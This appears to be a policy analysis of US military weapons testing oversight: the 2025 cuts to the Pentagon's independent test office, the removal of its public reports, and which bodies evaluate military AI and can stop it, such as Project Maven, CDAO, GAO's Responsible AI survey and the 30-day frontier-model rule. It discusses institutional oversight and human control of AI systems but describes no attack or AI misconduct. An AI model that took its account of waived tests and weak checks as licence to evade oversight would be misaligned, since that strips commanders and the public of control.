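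Officials credited the vehicles with saving thousands of lives, because crews survived bomb attacks in them much more often than in Humvees, the lighter vehicles they replaced. It is harder to tell how much the vehicles contributed to the fall in deaths, because most reached Iraq from late 2007 onward, when violence there was falling for other reasons. Insurgents also changed their bombs in response, and commanders may have sent the best-protected vehicles down the most dangerous roads. The economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan argued in 2012 that the vehicles had reduced deaths no more than cheaper armored Humvees had. The Pentagon rejected that conclusion.

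The explosions at Aberdeen are better evidence that the hulls protected people, because engineers controlled the size and position of each charge. They show only what happens when a bomb goes off under a vehicle, but the counter-bomb organization had no evidence as clear for many of its projects, partly because its job was harder. Engineers can test whether a hull keeps out a blast, but there is no obvious range test for whether a device discourages insurgents from planting bombs. Even so, the vehicle program had one office that was responsible for the design, received reports of faults and could change the next vehicle, while the counter-bomb organization paid for hundreds of projects that other people managed.

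### Combat as a test

Commanders who buy early often argue that combat is the best test because real enemies adapt in ways no test range can copy. A jammer that defeats every bomb in June may be useless by August, and the troops carrying it will know before any tester does. The Predator's history gives this argument some support. Its crews learned during operations over Bosnia and Kosovo how to work around flaws that formal testers reported later.

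Combat is good at exposing frequent faults that the crew can see and that have an obvious cause. If the gun truck's turret jams in dust, the crew will report it on the first dusty day. The rollovers and snagged wires were also faults of this kind.

Rare failures are different, because a long run without trouble is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. In early 2007 the SEAL submarine made nine trips, totaling 113 hours, without a failure. If it had been breaking down every 38 hours on average, it would still have had about a one-in-20 chance of such a run. The battery's safety was harder to judge. After the fire, a Pentagon official told Cavas that the boat's lithium-ion batteries had "gone through many cycles". If each recharge had carried a one-in-200 chance of a fire, the boat would still have had about a three-in-four chance of getting through 60 recharges safely, and its crew would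 have had good reason to trust it.

Slow wear can go unnoticed in the same way. The submarine's original aluminum tail was too weak to last the boat's lifetime, because uneven water flow kept flexing it. Engineers discovered this only when they recalculated the forces on the tail during the Navy's investigation of the two accidents, neither of which the Navy blamed on the flexing. Without the accidents, the boat might have carried SEALs for years before the metal cracked.

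Harm to other people is the problem users are least able to notice. When the gun truck misses a drone, its shells may land on a village two miles away. The crew will log the miss but probably won't hear about any harm to the village, and the villagers may not know whom to tell. A commander could use the truck for a year and sincerely but wrongly report that it had hurt no one. Testers on a range can measure where the shells land before the truck is used near people.

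Combat results are also poor evidence of whether a device works at all, because commanders send equipment where the danger is greatest. The first deliveries are usually too few for everyone, so a command could partly solve this problem by choosing by lot which of several similar units get the device first, then comparing their losses with those of the units still waiting. It could also keep a few devices at home and run them until they break.

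Troops in combat rarely have time to collect the results. The Army had a team in the war zone that gathered data on what counter-bomb equipment could and could not do. Military Times reported that the Army disbanded the team as it reduced its forces.

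## Whether independent testing survives

The Army could disband its data-gathering team with an order because no law required it to have one. The Pentagon test office has existed by law since 1983, so officials who found it a nuisance could not abolish it by order. In 1994, Pentagon officials asked Congress to narrow the office's powers and failed. In 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth left those powers alone but cut the office's staff and money.

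### The bill to narrow the office

In the early 1990s Congress had an advisory panel review defense purchasing laws and recommend which to simplify or repeal. In 1993 the panel complained that the test office supervised too much and demanded too much detail. The complaints had some basis, since every document the Director asked for took up the time of testers and engineers in the services. In 1994 the Pentagon proposed legislation to reduce the office's scope and authority, and GAO testified against it.

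The law Congress passed in October 1994 was meant to streamline purchasing, but it also strengthened the office. Amendment notes to the office's statute, reprinted on the legal website CustomsMobile, list the changes. The law gave the Director the right to go directly to the Secretary, which made up for part of what Congress had removed in 1993. It added live-fire testing to the office's work, which moved oversight of that testing away from the developers' side of the Pentagon, where James Burton had worked. It also required the Director to send Congress an unclassified version of any classified annual report.

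The office's opponents had to persuade Congress, where it still had supporters. All four senators who had introduced the 1983 bill were still in the Senate in 1994, but only Charles Grassley remained by May 2025.

### The developmental test office

Oversight of developmental testing had much less protection. After Congress split developmental from operational testing in 1983, an office under the Pentagon's acquisition chief oversaw tests during design. In 1999, during a drive to shrink headquarters, the Pentagon abolished it as a separate office. The operational test office took over supervision of the test ranges, and a small staff lower in the acquisition organization handled the rest.

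The Defense Science Board's 2008 findings on unreliable weapons helped persuade Congress to reverse the closure of the Pentagon's developmental testing office. In May 2009 the Weapon Systems Acquisition Reform Act created a director of developmental testing, who had to approve the developmental test plans of major programs and report to Congress every year. The office's ten-year absence cannot have started the decline in weapon reliability, because by the mid-1990s, before the office closed, most programs had already stopped running systems early and fixing what broke.

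The new director still worked for the acquisition chief. When Congress later split that chief's job in two, the developmental testers went to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who took office in 2018 and whose main task is to promote new technology. This gives the testers good access to programs, but they would find it harder than the operational test office to criticize a technology their own superior was promoting.

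### The cut of May 2025

In his memo of May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered staff cuts at the test office to begin at once. He could not change the office's legal duties. The office's statute also required enough staff to carry out those duties but gave no number, so he could still decide how many people did the work.

Published figures for the size of the cut differ because they count different things:

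- Press reports in 2025 gave 94 people before the cut, counting civilian and military staff together. The memo left at most 45, a fall of just over half.
- GAO counted 126 authorized civilian positions, which fell to 30, a cut of 76 percent. An authorized position may be vacant.
- A figure of 118 civilian positions probably lies behind the "approximately 74 percent" in an August 2026 letter to Hegseth from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, which Senator Warren's office (2026) published.

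GAO also gave the number of authorized civilian positions in each part of the office. The May 2025 numbers add up to 89, not 126, so the breakdown leaves out 37 positions, some of which may have been vacant.

| Part of the test office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
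| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The department had restored 15 positions by January 2026, so accounts that give only the figure of 30 are out of date. The cyber staff was almost back to its old size, but the land warfare staff, which would assess the gun truck, had five positions instead of 19. Their predecessors assessed the Javelin and the M1A2 tank.

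The office also lost its deputy directors, who belonged to the Senior Executive Service, the top rank of career officials. Action officers, the staff who assess individual weapons, now do the deputies' work from one grade below. According to the lawmakers' letter, GAO found that the deputies had put the office "on more equal standing" with the military officers in charge of weapons. The deputies also kept the office running during changes of director or administration, when political pressure on testers may be strongest.

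### Contractors, data and the oversight list

Hegseth's memo also ended all contractor support. Much of it came from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research center that had supplied analysts and managed the Pentagon's raw test data. The office's remaining staff then lost access to the central store of test data for about two months, while some of them were trying to take over the programs of colleagues who had just left. They also lost some of their secure rooms for reading classified material.

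The Director's legal right to see test records did not change. But a contractor ran the system that held the records, and access stopped when the contract did. The same thing could happen again. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the Pentagon needs its own store of digital test data.

The number of programs on the office's oversight list rose from 237 in fiscal 2021 to 265 in fiscal 2024, then fell by about a third to 173 in fiscal 2025. The watchdog group POGO reports a fall from 251 to 152. The office issues these lists irregularly, so the two counts probably come from lists of different dates. GAO attributed the decline to several factors, so the office did not necessarily drop all 92 programs for lack of staff.

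The office had about three programs for each civilian position in GAO's breakdown before the cut, nearly six just after it and just under four in January 2026. These ratios are a rough measure of the workload and understate it, because some positions are administrative and the contractors' analysts had gone. Even after the office shortened its list of programs and regained some staff, its people had more to do than before the cut.

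In February 2026 the office still oversaw only 15 of about 110 middle tier programs, although Congress had provided $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 for the office to look at more of them. The law does not require it to oversee any of these programs, so officials can drop one from the oversight list more easily than they can drop a major program.

### What the auditors could show

A Senate committee asked GAO to examine the reorganization, and GAO published its briefing on June 30, 2026. The action officers told GAO that they had been assigned more programs, programs in unfamiliar fields, or both. They thought weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. GAO concluded that the smaller staff limited how many programs the office could oversee and how closely it could oversee them.

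This is good evidence that the office has less capacity, but weaker evidence of harm to troops, because the auditors relied heavily on staff who had kept their jobs and had an interest in getting colleagues back. The auditors did not name a weapon that had been fielded with a fault the old office would have caught. Thirteen months was also too short for many such cases to appear. The M1A2's turret problems were known from the start and still took three years to resolve after testers reported them.

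GAO found that the reorganization also streamlined some processes. The office gained a technical director and a separate group for space and strategic weapons, which seems sensible given the Pentagon's plans for Golden Dome.

GAO made no formal recommendations this time, but it raised questions for Congress, including whether the law should require the office to oversee middle tier and classified programs in some form. It also asked whether the Director has enough authority to decide how many people the office needs and how senior its leaders should be. This question matters because a Director who cannot set the size of the staff depends on the Secretary for the staff needed to criticize the Secretary's programs.

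### The department's case

The department has added little to the memo's argument that the office's work was redundant and slowed deliveries. In an August 2025 letter to Warren, it acknowledged that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had taken part in the internal review behind the cut. Warren and Norcross wrote a year later that the department still had not given Congress a justification for the cut or the analysis of its effects that Congress had required. By June 2026, after the cut, the test office was analyzing its own workforce and workload in response to questions from Congress.

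Hegseth expected to save more than $300 million a year by shrinking the office, and Warren and Norcross put the cut in its budget at almost 80 percent. If both figures are right, the office had cost somewhat less than $400 million a year. One failure on the scale of the Sergeant York gun, which cost $1.8 billion in 1980s money, would cancel six years of savings. But nobody knows how often a smaller office would miss such a failure, or how often the larger one would have stopped it in time. The Pentagon approved several weapons over the larger office's objections.

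A better defense of the 2025 cut is that the services' own test agencies ran the tests before it and still do. On this view, the cut removed a second opinion, which is a smaller loss than losing the services' own assessments. But the services' testers told GAO in 1997 that an unpopular finding was easier to defend when the outside office supported it. Warren and Norcross also wrote that the services were reducing their own testing capabilities, so those assessments may be getting weaker too.

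### The reports leave the website

On July 30, 2026, the test office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. POGO found that the files were still online on August 17, reachable by exact address or through a search engine, and copied them to its own site. The test office's link to the current oversight list now works only for people with a Common Access Card, which the department issues to military personnel, officials and some contractors.

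So the reports had become hard to find but still existed, and the office had kept writing them. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) is dated March 2026, about two months after the legal deadline. Carroll Quade signed it as an official performing the duties of the director, without Senate confirmation. He wrote that the office had continued to provide "timely, rigorous, and independent evaluations". Checking that claim against earlier years requires the reports whose links the office removed.

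The department called the removal "a proactive measure designed to strengthen U.S. operational security posture". Taking down the links could protect very little, because officials had already cleared the reports for the public and copies had been circulating for up to 25 years. The security argument would be stronger for future reports, which might reveal weaknesses that an enemy does not yet know.

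POGO thinks the removal broke the law. One statute requires an unclassified version of the annual report with no restrictions on its distribution. That wording closes a gap in the 1994 rule, because officials can restrict a document without classifying it. A second statute requires the department to post on a public website the reports it must send to Congress. The department could argue that it still complied because the files stayed online, but nobody could find them from the office's own site, which is a poor way to post them.

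POGO had already warned in 2018 and 2022, under two different administrations, that public access to the office's work was shrinking. The pressure to restrict access therefore seems to come from more than one party, although the 2026 removal went further than the earlier restrictions.

### What Congress did about it

In December 2025, Congress responded to the staff cuts through the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026. Section 904 requires the Secretary of Defense to request enough money for the test office each year for the Director to carry out the position's legal duties. The request must also cover contracts with federally funded research centers such as the Institute for Defense Analyses.

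The older rule that the office must have enough staff had not prevented the cut, and the new rule on money is also weak because it applies to the funding request made by the Secretary, who made the cut. Warren and Norcross wrote that the GAO briefing showed the requirement was not being met. The briefing does show that the staff was overstretched, but it does not establish how much money would be "sufficient", which is open to argument.

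In the same act, Congress reduced the office's responsibilities by raising the cost at which a program counts as major and creating the testing route on which the Director cannot approve plans in advance. The act gave something to both the lawmakers who wanted faster purchasing and those who wanted to protect the test office, which ended up with a stronger claim to funding but less authority.

The next defense act was close to final in December 2026. In June the House Armed Services Committee proposed giving the Director enough deputy directors to supervise the office's work, all from the Senior Executive Service. The proposal, posted on the legislative website Bill Sponsor, would in effect reverse one of the 2025 changes. The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on July 22, eight days before the reports' links disappeared, according to POGO (2026). The Senate's 50 to 46 vote on taking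 up its own version was not enough to bring it to the floor.

After further negotiation, the House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated December 8, keeps a section on the deputy directors. The bill was not yet law on that date. The section now also covers the availability of annual reports, which the committee's June text did not mention. The addition looks like a response to the removal in July.

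The bill's June text would also have had the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering certify whether the services' budgets for developmental testing were adequate, and tell Congress through the Secretary which were not. The December version replaces "certification" with "guidance" in that section's heading, so the power may have shrunk during the negotiations. Both versions provide for a repository connected with testing. In the June text it is a directory of test facilities, which would not give the test office control of its data.

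One section would bar trainee pilots from flying the Air Force's new T-7 jet until testing and corrections are complete. Congress would be imposing the kind of stop that the Director has never been able to order. It can do this for a single aircraft, but only if someone tells its members that the aircraft has a problem.

### Independence before and after

The changes weakened some of the five parts of independence more than others. The ratings in this table are judgments based on how freely the office could act in practice before and after the changes.

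| Part of independence | Before May 2025 | December 2026 | What the law protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the testers | Strong. The Senate confirmed the Director, and senior career deputies gave continuity | Moderate. An acting director signed the latest report, and the senior deputies are gone | The Director's post. The fiscal 2027 bill would add the deputies |
| Who pays | Moderate. Programs paid for their tests, and the Secretary proposed the office's budget | Weak. The office lost almost 80 percent of its budget | Since December 2025, a budget request large enough for the legal duties |
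| Who controls access | Strong. The Director could see records and send observers | Moderate. The rights remain, with fewer people to use them and less secure space | The right to records and observers, but not the data system or the rooms |
| Who may publish | Strong, with some earlier restrictions | Moderate. Congress gets the reports, but the public has trouble finding them | An unrestricted report to Congress, and public posting |
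| Who may stop fielding | Weak. The Director could only refuse to approve a test plan | Weaker. The power covers fewer programs | Approval of plans on major programs outside the new testing route |

The Director kept almost all of the office's formal rights. The damage was to things the law left largely to the Secretary's judgment, such as the number and seniority of staff and the contracts that supported them. Similarly, the British ministry still had airworthiness rules in the years before the Nimrod fire, but it had cut back the engineers who could make them work.

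Legal rights are still useful to a weak office. A new administration could refill the posts within a year or two, and the Director would still have the right to see data and report to Congress. The developmental test office had no such rights in 1999, and its recovery took ten years and an act of Congress. Experienced staff are harder to replace. An analyst who left in June 2025 after 20 years of assessing armored vehicles may not want to come back, and a replacement would take years to learn when to doubt a program manager's reassurances.

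The gun truck's manager would submit an operational test plan to the reduced office early on. If the truck were a major program, the Director would still have to approve the plan in writing. An action officer would have to notice that it contained no trials with friendly helicopters nearby, just as somebody had to notice what the Navy's P-8A plan left out. Under the old staffing, that officer might well have been a specialist in ground weapons, with a deputy director to back up an objection. In 2026 the officer might be covering for a colleague, and would have to argue with a general without a deputy director's support.

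## Where military AI programs and their evaluators sit

The gun truck's radar and turret are ordinary engineering, but the software that distinguishes drones from helicopters would probably be a machine-learning model, trained on examples rather than programmed with rules. The Pentagon has separate offices for such software and has moved them often. Since 2017, its main AI organizations have reported to an intelligence official, the chief information officer, the Deputy Secretary and the research chief. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also wants a combat command for drones. Through most of these moves, the people who tested the software worked for the organization that was building it or wanted to use it.

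### Project Maven

In April 2017 Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work set up Project Maven because drones were sending back more video than analysts could watch. He placed it under the Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence, whose analysts were its intended users. The software picks out objects in images and video and, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, flags unusual activity for analysts in near real time. Troops in the Middle East had a first version by December 2017.

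Maven did its own testing through an internal team led by Jane Pinelis, a statistician. The team measured the models, studied how well people worked with them and advised the project's leaders on whether to field them. This is roughly what supporters of embedded testing want, and it suited the early Maven because an analyst lost only a few seconds when a model mistook a bus for a truck, and the project could retrain the model quickly.

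Testing mattered more once commands began using Maven to find targets. By February 2024 it was helping U.S. Central Command choose targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. That month Bloomberg published figures from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which had used Maven heavily in exercises. The corps's soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven could do so about 60 percent of the time, and under 30 percent in snow. The figures came from a user of the system, but the corps was unusually frank and included a human baseline, as a good test should. The drop in snow suggests that a model needs a new test whenever it moves to a new climate.

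The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite and aerial images, took over most of Maven in 2023. Reuters reported that in March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered Maven's transfer to the Pentagon's central AI office, with the Army handling future contracts with Palantir, the main supplier. Feinberg also decided to make Maven a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the budget. That status does not by itself bring in outside testers, because the Pentagon test office would still have to put Maven on its oversight list.

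### The Joint AI Center and its successor

Besides Maven, the department wanted an office for AI in general. In June 2018 it set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center under the chief information officer, who oversees the department's computers and networks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). The center was to coordinate AI projects costing more than $15 million a year. Most of its own early missions were far from combat, such as disaster relief, troops' health and predicting when equipment would need maintenance. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who had led Maven, became its first director, and Pinelis later took charge of its testing. In early 2022 the center signed agreements that let Pentagon offices hire any of 79 companies to test AI, for up to $249 million in all.

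By then Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks had decided to replace the center. In December 2021 she created the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which reported directly to her. The CDAO writes AI policy and supplies guidance, training and tools. The military services and defense agencies, which the Pentagon calls components, carry out the policy, so each mostly evaluates its own systems. The CDAO can advise on a test, but it lacks the power of the Navy's submarine engineers because a component generally does not need its approval to field a system.

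The AI office reported to the Deputy Secretary, but its authority remained unclear. In November 2024 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the office was overdue in writing both its AI policy and a plan for carrying out the department's AI strategy. Without these documents, other offices did not know exactly what it was responsible for, and its role became confused with the chief information officer's.

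On August 14, 2025, Feinberg moved the AI office under the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering. The Congressional Research Service calls this "an effective demotion". Shanahan, by then retired, thought the move signaled to the force that AI was not a priority. Supporters replied that one official could now take AI from the laboratory to the battlefield. The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, had once reported to the same under secretary, and senior officials reportedly felt this reduced its influence. Congress later required its director to report directly to the Secretary.

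Both sides argued about how fast AI would reach the troops, but the move also affected testing. The under secretary already oversaw developmental testing, so one official became responsible for both that testing and the Pentagon's AI guidance. This could help, because the AI office has people who understand models and the developmental testing staff includes people who understand weapons. But if the under secretary is in a hurry, neither group can appeal to anyone below the Deputy Secretary. The Pentagon test office is outside that chain, but it had lost most of its staff less than three months before the move.

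### What GAO found in October 2026

GAO's study, published on October 14, 2026, gives the best picture of how the components were applying the department's Responsible AI rules. In February 2020 the Defense Secretary adopted five ethical principles for AI, two of which bear directly on testing. Systems should be reliable, with testing throughout their lives, and governable, meaning that people can detect unintended behavior and switch the system off. A 2021 memo turned the principles into six tenets, and a 2022 plan listed 64 tasks for carrying them out.

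GAO surveyed ten Defense Department components and asked each about one AI system. The components were the five armed services, two operational commands (Special Operations Command and Cyber Command), and three agencies that deal with military intelligence, satellite images and weapons of mass destruction. The systems included target-recognition software and AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports many of the answers.

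| What the component reported | Number out of 10 |
|---|---|
| It had set up, or begun to set up, an oversight body | 9 |
| It had taken steps to set up oversight activities | 7 |
| It would monitor the system's outputs continuously after deployment | 7 (the other 3 did not know) |
| It had identified operational risks | 6 |
| None of the system's requirements matched the Responsible AI tenets | 4 |

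The last row matters most for testing. If nobody has specified how often the gun truck may misidentify a helicopter, no result in a developmental test can count as a failure. The components seem to have done better at creating committees than at setting requirements that testers could measure. The three components that could not say whether anyone would monitor the system are also a concern, because a model's accuracy can fall when the enemy repaints a vehicle or the season changes.

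GAO warned that ten systems cannot represent the whole department, which had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026 and probably had more. The answers came from the components, which had some reason to present their systems favorably. GAO collected the answers between June 12 and August 14, 2025, though it updated its summaries of the systems through March 2026. The survey closed the day Feinberg moved the AI office, so it cannot show whether the move made oversight better or worse.

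Some of the trouble began while the AI office still reported to the Deputy Secretary. The Responsible AI Working Council, where components were supposed to share problems, stopped meeting in late 2024 and resumed in August 2025. Officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Four components told GAO that they had difficulties during the gap that the council could have helped with. The Air Force, for example, had trouble finding out what others were doing while it built its own oversight. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the council still has no charter, and GAO warned that it could lapse again.

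The division that runs the program had filled only three of its ten authorized positions in February 2026. A 2023 memo provided for all ten, including an AI ethicist. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the AI office was restructuring after its move. In April 2026 its records listed 29 of the 64 tasks as unfinished. With 378 known systems, a staff of three would have 126 each, and a full staff of ten would have about 38 each. These ratios overstate the burden because the components do most of the work, but three people cannot examine many systems closely.

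The division's responsibilities can also conflict. Officials told GAO that it was supposed to build trust through rigorous assessment and testing, and also to streamline policy and regulatory barriers. These goals are compatible when the barrier is a redundant form, but when it is a slow test, the division has to decide whether to defend or remove it.

Two components described obstacles that more staff would not remove. The Marine Corps said the Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, which military AI often depends on. The Air Force said it could not learn enough about the data, algorithms or characteristics of companies' proprietary models. Testers can still measure what such a model does, but they have more difficulty predicting where it will fail.

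GAO recommended that the AI office write a charter for the council and address the division's staffing needs, and the department agreed with both recommendations. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out older recommendations on AI. In one of these, GAO had asked for a timeline for defining and identifying the department's AI workforce. The department had said it would label the relevant jobs by September 2026 but needed more money, and a year before that date it had reported no progress. It would be hard for the department to plan for enough AI testers without knowing how many it already has.

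### Thirty days to field a new model

Hegseth set a much faster pace in January 2026 with his *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. He told the department to give users new frontier models, companies' most capable general-purpose systems, within 30 days of their public release. He also created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive requirements set by department policy rather than law, including testing requirements. He argued that moving too slowly was a greater risk than using AI imperfectly aligned with its users' intentions.

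The board cannot waive the operational tests that the law requires for major weapons programs, but most rules written specifically for AI are department policy. These include the ethical principles, the Responsible AI tenets, the directive on autonomous weapons and a manual on testing AI-enabled systems that the Pentagon test office issued in December 2024. Officials can lawfully waive all of them unless another law prevents it. A chatbot or targeting aid that never becomes a major program could then reach troops without any test by outsiders.

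Hegseth also told the AI office to align existing policy with his strategy. According to GAO, he called for measurements of what new AI contributes to the mission. Such measurements are useful, but they differ from measurements of how often a model fails dangerously.

He also wanted models without usage restrictions that might limit lawful military work. This removed one possible check from outside the government. In early 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, partly because it thought current models were too unreliable for such weapons. The department designated the company a supply chain risk. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic asked a federal appeals court in October 2026 to rehear its challenge.

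The department has a strong argument that an unelected company should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. It also cannot base its plans on software that a supplier might withdraw. But whether a model is reliable enough to choose targets is an engineering question, and the supplier may know the answer better than the department does. In the Navy's submarine program, a government engineer can object on those grounds and enforce the objection. The January strategy did not create a similar post for AI.

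### The department's case for speed

AI models go out of date much faster than gun barrels. Suppose companies release a better model every three months and the Pentagon needs a year to approve one. Troops would always be using a model four generations old, while an enemy could use the newest one the day it came out.

Delaying a better model can also make AI less safe. If the old model mislabels 40 of every 1,000 objects and the new one mislabels 20, a unit that checks 1,000 objects a month would make 120 extra mistakes during a six-month delay. A tester who holds back the better model has some responsibility for the errors of the worse one. President Donald Trump made a related argument in June 2026, criticizing earlier administrations for bureaucracy that slowed AI adoption while competitors went ahead with little concern for human oversight. If officials write test rules that nobody can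 meet in time, units may also use commercial tools without permission.

These are good reasons to shorten the approval of an AI system that drafts memos or sorts maintenance records, because a person can notice and correct most of its errors. They are less persuasive for the model that aims the gun truck. A new model may make fewer mistakes overall but different ones, which the crew will not have learned to catch.

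Rare faults also take time to rule out. If testers want to be 95 percent confident that the gun aims at a friendly helicopter in fewer than one in 1,000 encounters, they need about 3,000 trials without such a mistake. At 100 trials a day, that would take all 30 days. When the next model arrived three months later, they would have to repeat the trials unless they could show that the change did not affect how the gun picks targets.

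The department's older documents described testing as a way to speed adoption. GAO notes that the 2022 plan aimed to do this by giving troops a reason to trust AI. Soldiers may refuse to use a targeting aid that has failed them once, as they have with other unreliable equipment. The older and newer views are compatible if officials sort AI systems by the harm they could do and save the long tests for the dangerous ones. However, the 30-day rule applies to the release of a model, and the same model could be used in both a memo-writing tool and a weapon.

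### Test methods from the intelligence agencies

On June 5, 2026, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which replaced President Joe Biden's October 2024 memorandum. Trump told the military and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, but he also required "rigorous" testing and systems that are reliable, robust and controllable. The memorandum's definitions would be useful to a tester. Robustness, for example, covers how a system performs outside its intended operating conditions, which for the gun truck could mean fog or an unfamiliar type of helicopter.

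Trump gave the job of writing the test methods to the Defense Secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), and to the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the country's intelligence agencies. They had 120 days, until October 3, to submit standard methods to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director for review.

The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. It is probably the best place in the government to learn whether an enemy could steal a model, corrupt its training data or trick it with altered images. It has much less experience judging whether a soldier in a bouncing truck will notice that the screen is wrong. Service test agencies know far more about that, but Trump did not give them or the Pentagon test office a role in writing the methods, although the Defense Secretary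 could still consult them. Writing the methods also does not give the NSA any power to refuse a system that fails.

The memorandum set several other deadlines:

- **September 3:** The Defense Secretary was to update the directive on autonomous weapons. Other officials owed a government-wide policy on AI in national security systems, a classified annex, and a plan for computing resources that includes an AI test range.
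- **October 3:** Besides the test methods, the intelligence agencies and the Pentagon owed a joint strategy for managing AI risks.

The department does not appear to have published a new autonomous weapons directive by early December 2026, though it could have issued one without publicity. If so, Congress should know, because a 2023 law requires the Secretary to tell the defense committees within 30 days of changing the directive. Outsiders may never learn whether the test methods arrived on time, since the memorandum calls for publication only "where appropriate".

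Directive 3000.09 is the nearest thing to a technical authority for autonomous weapons. The January 2023 version calls for realistic developmental and operational testing, and for new testing when a system's behavior changes. Three senior officials must approve most weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action, before development and again before fielding. The Deputy Secretary can waive their review when there is an urgent military need.

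The gun truck might not need that approval. The directive exempts some weapons that defend a crewed vehicle against sudden attacks under an operator's supervision, provided they target objects such as drones and not people. The exemption is reasonable because nobody can approve each shot against a swarm arriving in seconds, but it would leave the helicopter problem to the Army's own testers.

So the directive's definitions partly determine who reviews a weapon. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that disagreement over the meaning of "autonomous weapons" was a serious gap and that the department should update the existing definitions instead of starting over. Even a small update could move many weapons into or out of the senior officials' review. A narrower definition would speed up fielding without anyone waiving a test.

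### The Commerce Department's testing center

The best-known government AI testers work outside the Pentagon, at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It began under Biden as the U.S. AI Safety Institute and took its present name in June 2025. It tests companies' models, usually with their agreement, for dangers such as the ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Biden's October 2024 memorandum made it the government's main contact for companies that volunteered models for such tests. A month later, the institute formed a task force on national security risks whose members included the Pentagon's AI office and the NSA.

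Trump's memorandum rescinded Biden's, and it was not addressed to the Commerce Secretary and gave the Commerce Department no task. The center therefore has no formal role in testing military AI, although the Pentagon could still use its results or ask for its help. Three days earlier, Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for assessing frontier models' cyber capabilities, according to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026). A commander might learn from such an assessment that a model could break into networks, but not whether it can tell a drone from a helicopter.

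Several organizations therefore evaluate some part of military AI, and few of them can stop a system.

| Evaluator | What it looks at | Can it stop a system? |
|---|---|---|
| The company that makes the model | General behavior and misuse, before release | It can refuse to sell, but the department rejects limits on lawful uses |
| Commerce Department center | Dangerous capabilities, usually with the company's agreement | No |
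| The Pentagon's AI office | Policy, guidance and tools for the components | Generally no |
| NSA and the Director of National Intelligence | Standard test methods | No, under the June 2026 memorandum |
| The component that builds or buys the system | The system in its intended use | Yes, but it usually wants the system |
| Senior officials under the autonomous weapons directive | Weapons that select and attack targets, with exceptions | Yes, unless the Deputy Secretary waives the review |
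| Service test agencies and the Pentagon test office | Major programs and others on the oversight list | Only by delaying a major program's test plan |

The component knows the system best and has the clearest power to reject it, but it also has the strongest reason not to. Congress created the Pentagon test office because of this same conflict of interest, but the office oversees only those AI programs large or visible enough to get on its list.

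### Who would test for the drone command

In 2026 Hegseth began moving drones out of the services' separate programs. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported in July that he had ordered a new "direct reporting portfolio manager" for offensive and defensive unmanned systems. The job title resembles that of General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome. In November Hegseth also issued guidance to shorten the approval process for buying and fielding weapons that shoot down drones, according to *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). The gun truck would fall under both changes.

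The larger plan is Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on September 30, 2026. It would unite the military's scattered drone efforts under a four-star officer. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* that Hegseth complained the purchasing system cannot keep up with technology. He compared cheap drones to the English longbows that defeated French knights at Agincourt in 1415, and named the planning team Project Agincourt.

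Owen West, on leave as head of the Defense Innovation Unit, runs the team with Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL who has led the development of unmanned systems. Both report directly to Hegseth. Vincent (2026) obtained their November 30 memo and describes it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The memo calls for the command to reach initial operating capability by October 1, 2027. West and Strasiser plan to consult Congress by the end of December about "acquisition and service-like authorities" and to send Trump their choice of commander by January 7.

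The milestones that Vincent lists cover robotics careers, legal powers and the commander, but not testing, so nobody outside the planning team can yet say who would test for the command. It could borrow the services' testers, as Special Operations Command did when Navy testers evaluated its new submersible. They would be experienced and would not work for the commander, but they would have to fit in testing the command's drones alongside their own services' weapons. The command could also create its own test unit, which would know drones better but have more trouble contradicting the commander. Or it could rely on companies' demonstrations and reports from troops, which would be the fastest option but the least likely to catch a rare fault.

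The Pentagon test office could oversee whichever arrangement Hegseth chooses, but the law might not require it to. If the command spent $300 million on each of 20 kinds of drone, it would spend $6 billion, well over the $4.5 billion in procurement spending at which a program becomes major. Yet none of the 20 would qualify unless officials grouped them or designated them as major. Small separate purchases make sense for drones because the command can drop a bad model cheaply, but they would also keep almost everything it buys outside the strictest testing laws.

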